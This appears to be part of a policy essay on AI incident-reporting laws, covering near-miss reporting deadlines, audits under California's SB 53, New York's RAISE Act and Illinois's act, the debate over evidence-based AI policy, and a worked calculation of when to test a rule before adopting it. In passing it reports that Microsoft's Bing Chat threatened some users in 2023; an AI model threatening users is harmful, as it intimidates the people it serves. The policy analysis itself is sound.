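The Friday case tests when the clock starts, and it has already happened. Ireland's regulator fined Twitter in 2020, partly for reporting a data breach late under Europe's 72-hour rule for data breaches. An internal mistake had delayed word of the breach, and the regulator held that Twitter should have known sooner. The monitoring failure case tests whether a company must report something it only suspects.

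The organiser should also watch how much the groups can find out in three days. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion, and had so much to examine that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A developer could hardly write a full account of such an event in three days.

After the exercise, about 15 people record forecasts without seeing each other's. They could include former security staff from developers, aviation regulators, lawyers who advise companies on data breaches, and people with a good record in forecasting tournaments. A language model can supply one more forecast. Each forecaster sees the comparable cases and the disputed incidents, then answers the question about auditors and logs twice, once for the current draft and once for a version that bars penalties based on a report filed on time.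 Each answer includes a best estimate and an 80% range. Only one version will become law, so nobody can score the forecast for the other.

Before the first forecast comes in, the sponsor writes down what would change the draft. The thresholds here are illustrations.

| Result | Change to the draft |
|---|---|
| Groups disagree about two or more of the six incidents | Rewrite the definition and use the disputed incidents as examples in official guidance |
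| Most groups spend the 72 hours working out what happened | Require a short notice within 72 hours and a full account within 30 days |
| The median forecast is at least 15 points higher with protection from penalties | Protect companies that report on time, unless they caused the event deliberately or concealed part of it |
| The median forecast is below 50% in both versions | Stop relying on companies' own reports, and have auditors search their logs |

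The right threshold for the last row depends on what the reports are for. A 35% reporting rate is too low if the state wants to punish every concealed near miss, but it may be enough to learn which controls fail. If a weakness causes ten near misses in a year, and each has an independent 35% chance of being reported, there is a 99% chance that the state will learn of at least one. That estimate is too optimistic if companies hide the same embarrassing kind of failure every time.

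Aviation in Denmark shows that incomplete reports can be useful. The Danish aviation authority found many cases of aircraft or vehicles straying onto runways, mostly in leisure flying and at a single airport with a complicated layout. It began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported cases in private aviation rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, which would have made the campaign look like a failure at the time. The rise was probably due in part to pilots becoming more aware of the problem, and by 2006 reported cases had fallen to nine.

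Near misses, unlike serious incidents, may also be common enough to estimate how often developers report them on time. If auditors find 400 near misses in the logs of 12 developers, and 160 were reported to the state on time, the rate is 40%, give or take about 5 points. The true margin of error is wider because near misses at the same company tend to be handled the same way, so the auditors should publish a separate figure for each developer.

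## When to act before the evidence is in

The most serious objection to testing a rule's assumptions before acting on them is the delay. People who want no rule can always ask for one more test. A legislature that insisted on strong evidence about how developers will behave could wait for years, because the relevant incidents are rare, and any harm would continue in the meantime.

A demand for evidence can speed up a decision or slow it down, depending on who has to produce the evidence. In March 2020, the untested claim that people would tire of Covid restrictions was an argument for waiting, so the 681 scientists who asked the government for its evidence were questioning the delay. In debates about new AI rules, the people who want to act usually have to produce the evidence.

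### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, make the fullest case against demanding too much evidence before acting. They agree that policymakers need evidence, but point out that industries facing regulation, including tobacco and fossil fuels, have often called for more research as a way to delay it. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped to run its campaign of delay: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They also print three calls for more research with the subject removed and invite readers to guess the source. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about an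 AI bill in California.

The resemblance shows that the argument is easy to misuse, but not that it is always wrong. An honest sceptic and a company that is stalling can both make it. One way to tell them apart is to ask what result would satisfy them, and by what date.

Casper and colleagues' second argument is harder to answer. Much of the evidence about AI belongs to the companies, which choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, for example, the company never published a report explaining why. Some dangers also leave no record until it is too late. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew in 1986. A government that waits for evidence may therefore learn mainly about harms that are familiar, easy to measure and not too embarrassing for the companies.

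Casper and colleagues propose separating rules about what developers may do with AI (substantive regulation) from rules about how they go about it (process regulation). Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban on some use of AI, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, such as a duty to report incidents, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registering models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

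A 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues, who make the article one of their main targets, object that its proposals are too vague to act on and that five of the co-authors had not disclosed their ties to companies that regulation might affect.

Despite this disagreement, both sides want early rules that produce evidence. Bommasani and largely the same colleagues have since recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards, and protect outsiders who test models in good faith. They too cite the tobacco industry as a warning. The two sides still disagree about some details. Bommasani's group warns against relying entirely on computing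 power to decide which models a rule covers, while Casper and colleagues think it may be the only practical measure for now. The American frontier AI laws now contain several of the rules both sides favour.

Their debate is mostly about how much evidence of danger a government needs, and less about whether people will do what a rule requires, though process rules depend on that as well. Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring developers to register large models practically negligible, since the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. That is reasonable for registration but too optimistic for incident reporting. If developers fail to notice or report their incidents, the state will receive no reports, and opponents of regulation can cite their absence as proof that nothing is going wrong. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who put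 dangers in writing. A state can adopt a reporting duty before the evidence is in, but it should immediately start checking the reports against some other record.

Casper and colleagues also answer the complaint that their 15 goals would burden developers, pointing out that the leading companies have already promised to meet the most demanding ones. But outsiders could confirm only about half of what AI companies promised the White House. If companies aren't keeping such promises, a law that enforces them will burden developers more than Casper and colleagues suggest, and will also do more good.

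### What a test is worth

A simple calculation shows when a state should wait for a test. Suppose a rule would avert 100 units of harm if companies comply and none if they don't. It costs 20 units either way, and there is a 60% chance that they will comply. On average, adopting it now is worth

*0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40*

Now suppose a perfect test could reveal in advance whether companies will comply. The state would adopt the rule only if the result was good, so it would gain 80 units in 60% of cases and lose nothing in the rest:

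*0.6 × (100 − 20) = 48, minus the harm done by waiting*

The test is worth 8 units on average because it avoids the 20-unit loss in the 40% of cases where the rule would fail. If waiting does more than 8 units of harm, the state should adopt the rule without testing it.

If the rule's costs and benefits are spread evenly over the next five years, and a delay uses up some of that time, each year of waiting loses a fifth of the 48 units, or 9.6. The test therefore has to finish within 10 months. Trials of government letters and reminders typically take 7 to 11 months, so the choice between testing first and acting now is close.

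The answer depends heavily on how likely companies are to comply:

| Chance of compliance | Value of adopting now | Value with a perfect test, before the cost of waiting | Value of the test | Longest test worth waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 72 | 2 | 7 weeks |
| 60% | 40 | 48 | 8 | 10 months |
| 30% | 10 | 24 | 14 | 35 months |

If the chance of compliance is below 20%, the rule's cost exceeds its expected benefit, so the state shouldn't adopt it without a test. Legislators can also use the calculation to question each other. With these costs, anyone who wants a two-year study before adopting the rule should believe the chance of compliance is below about 38%. Someone who thinks it is 60% is asking for too much delay.

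Real tests make mistakes, and even a small error rate greatly reduces their value. A test that is right 90% of the time, whether or not companies would comply, is worth 2.4 units, compared with 8 for a perfect test. A test that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing, because even a bad result would leave a 27% chance that companies would comply, and the rule is worth adopting at anything above 20%. The state would adopt the rule whatever the test found, so it has no reason to wait for the result.

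Rules that are hard to repeal make testing more valuable. If a failed rule stayed in force for decades and cost 50 units instead of 20, a perfect test would be worth 20 units. Against that, a state can learn from the rule itself. Suppose it adopts the rule now, discovers within a year whether companies comply, and repeals the rule if they don't. Failure then costs only one year's share of the 20 units, which is 4, and the average value is

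*0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 4 = 46.4*

Adopting the rule now, testing it and repealing it if it fails is better than adopting it and never checking (40) or running a year-long test first (38.4). But this depends on the legislature repealing a failed rule. If the chance of repeal is only even, the value falls to 43.2. The advantage also shrinks if companies pay most of the costs at the start, for example to build new monitoring systems, because repeal can't recover that money.

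Spreading the harm evenly over five years is another simplification. In an epidemic, a week's delay at the start can do more harm than a month's delay later, and a single AI disaster could do all its harm in a day. The averages also don't show who bears the harm. The state's delay saves money for a developer but not for the people its models might hurt.

### Adopting a rule and testing it at once

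A legislature that adopts a rule before the evidence is in should decide at the same time how it will find out whether the rule works. For example, the critical assumption in the bill on reporting near misses is that developers will report, within 72 hours, at least half of the near misses they notice.

The assumption register already names an owner for this prediction. Once the law is in force, the owner also needs the authority to collect the data and no reason to prefer a favourable result. The head of the office that receives the reports would be a poor choice, and a state auditor would be a better one. In New York City, the agency that enforced the hiring law saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and only the State Comptroller's auditors discovered that most test calls never reached the agency.

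The bill also needs a baseline measured before the rule takes effect. It could require developers to keep their agents' logs starting six months before the reporting duty begins, so that auditors can count near misses before and after. California's SB 53 did not require such a baseline, so when the state publishes its first figures on critical safety incidents, it will have no official count from 2025 to compare them with.

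The law should also set each review date according to what an auditor can learn by then. After six months, an auditor can check whether the reporting form works and whether anyone reads the reports. Estimating the share of near misses that developers report may take two years, because the auditor needs enough cases from each company. Reviews should come out early in a legislative session, while there is still time to pass an amendment.

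Finally, the law needs to specify what result would trigger a change. Bommasani's group recommends agreeing in advance how policy will respond to particular evidence, as governments sometimes do in fiscal and climate policy. People who disagree about whether a problem will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. For the near-miss bill, the trigger might read: "If the auditor's report of 30 June 2029 finds that large developers reported fewer than 50% of near misses on time, they must give the auditor continuous access to their monitoring logs from 1 January 2030."

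The new duty should begin automatically unless the legislature votes to stop it. It should also begin if the auditor's report never appears, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty by delaying the audit. The percentage of near misses reported has to come from logs that the auditor has examined, since developers could raise their own figure by recording fewer events as near misses. A trigger can also relax a rule. For example, if developers report 95% of near misses for three years in a row, the state could audit them every second year.

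Many laws instead have an expiry date, after which they lapse unless the legislature renews them. This forces a review, but it is risky for a safety rule because opponents could end a rule that works just by blocking the renewal vote.

### The checks already in state law

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois all include reviews. None of the laws has an automatic trigger like the one above, and each review leaves out something important.

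The Governor of California (2025) announced SB 53 with a promise that the Department of Technology would recommend "appropriate updates to the law" every year. The duty in the act is narrower. According to the text published by AGORA, the department must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report, due by 1 January 2027, could reveal that the computing threshold no longer identifies the most dangerous models, or that outsiders can't tell which companies the law covers. But the department doesn't have to examine whether those companies comply, or review the definition of "critical safety incident", which failed in July 2026. The governor's separate recommendations in November did address incident reporting, but only after a highly publicised break-in.

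California's Office of Emergency Services must also produce its first summary of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027. If it lists several incidents, the legislature will learn that developers sometimes report them, and perhaps which kinds of failure are most common. The summary covers incidents the office has reviewed, so a backlog could lower the total. A rise from two incidents to six could mean that more incidents occurred or that developers reported a larger share of them. The act doesn't require the office to recommend changes. New York's and Illinois's annual reports, which start in 2028 and 2029, must include any updates to the law that the responsible agency recommends.

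New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the required reports won't show whether developers meet it. According to the New York State Senate's text, a report must give the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to say when the developer recognised the incident, which is when the 72 hours start. A developer that reports a 1 March incident on 20 March could be on time or more than two weeks late. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new state office can make rules, so the office could probably fix this by adding a line to the form. Ideally, the form would ask both when an employee first recorded the event and when the company decided it was reportable.

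All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same words. An incident that a developer reports to New York should therefore usually be in California's files too, and officials could look for reports that one state received and another didn't. New York's office may share reports with other governmental entities. California's law mentions only its own legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which may not include agencies in other states, so New York may have to share its reports first.

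This comparison can catch a developer that reports inconsistently, but not one that reports nothing to any state. It also can't reveal a gap in the shared definition. If New York and Illinois interpret that definition as California does, the Hugging Face intrusion would have fallen outside all three laws. Three states with no reported incidents would therefore provide little more reassurance than one, because the same companies would have applied the same definition to the same events.

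The overlap also makes it hard to learn whether a short deadline works better than a long one. Once a developer has written a report in time for New York, it may as well send it to California too. If reports reach California faster in 2027 than in 2026, the reason could be New York's deadline or the lawsuit against OpenAI, and there may be too few reports to tell which.

Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028 and should reveal more than any of these summaries. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to the unredacted versions of what a large developer publishes, along with other materials they reasonably need. They must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, which include following the company's own safety framework. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, so it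 can't lawfully hide a bad result. Officials in California and New York will also be able to read the findings.

The audit covers the act's section on frameworks and transparency, but not the next section, which requires incident reports. An auditor may still examine how a company handles incidents, because the company's framework has to describe this, but nobody has to check whether the company sent the state every report it should have. This may be a drafting mistake, because elsewhere the act lets developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead only if those rules require independent audits that cover incident reporting. The legislature could fix this by extending the audit to the reporting section, which would create the second record that California's and New York's reporting systems also lack.

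Even a thorough audit can't show that a framework is strict enough. The developer writes the framework, and one with few commitments is easy to follow. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The act bars either from having a financial interest in the other and bars payments that depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again next year. If the first reports list almost no deviations, Illinois should compare the frameworks with their 2027 versions before it concludes that the companies have become more careful.

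### Claims against regulation

Opponents of AI rules make behavioural predictions too. They say that companies will leave, that products will arrive late, or that engineers will spend their time on paperwork instead of research. A legislature that rejects a rule because of these claims is relying on them just as much as a legislature that adopts one because it expects companies to comply. They belong in the same assumption register, with the company or trade group that makes the claim as the owner. For SB 53, the entries might look like this, with illustrative thresholds:

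| Claim | Testable version | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will leave | By the end of 2028, at least two large developers will have stopped offering new models in California because of the law | No more than one has |
| Californians will get new products late | New models will reach California at least 30 days after they reach places without such a law | The typical gap is under a week |
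| Compliance will crowd out research | Large developers will spend over 5% of their researchers' time on the law | They spend under 1% |

Results between the two thresholds would leave the claim unsettled. Anyone can check the first two from public announcements. The companies hold the records needed to check the third, so a company that wants legislators to act on the claim should let an auditor see them.

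The drafter should then ask whether the claim is critical. In the worked example, adopting the rule now has a net value of 40 units, assuming it costs 20. If opponents convince the legislature that the cost is 30, the net value is still 30. The cost would have to reach 60, three times the original estimate, before the rule stopped being worth adopting. Opponents can therefore be right that a rule will cost more than its supporters admit without that being a good reason to reject it.

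Predictions like these sometimes come true. Apple kept its main AI features off iPhones in the European Union for about five months after American users got them, and blamed the EU's competition rules. But if a safety rule makes a developer fix a dangerous fault before releasing a model, the delay shows that the rule is working. Counting late releases would treat that delay as a failure, so the register should include the reason for each delay as well as its length.

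OpenAI's warning that SB 1047 would chill the AI economy remains untested. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody found out what it would have done to the industry, and SB 53 requires much less of developers. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has now asked California for a tougher law, but that request doesn't show that the warning was false.
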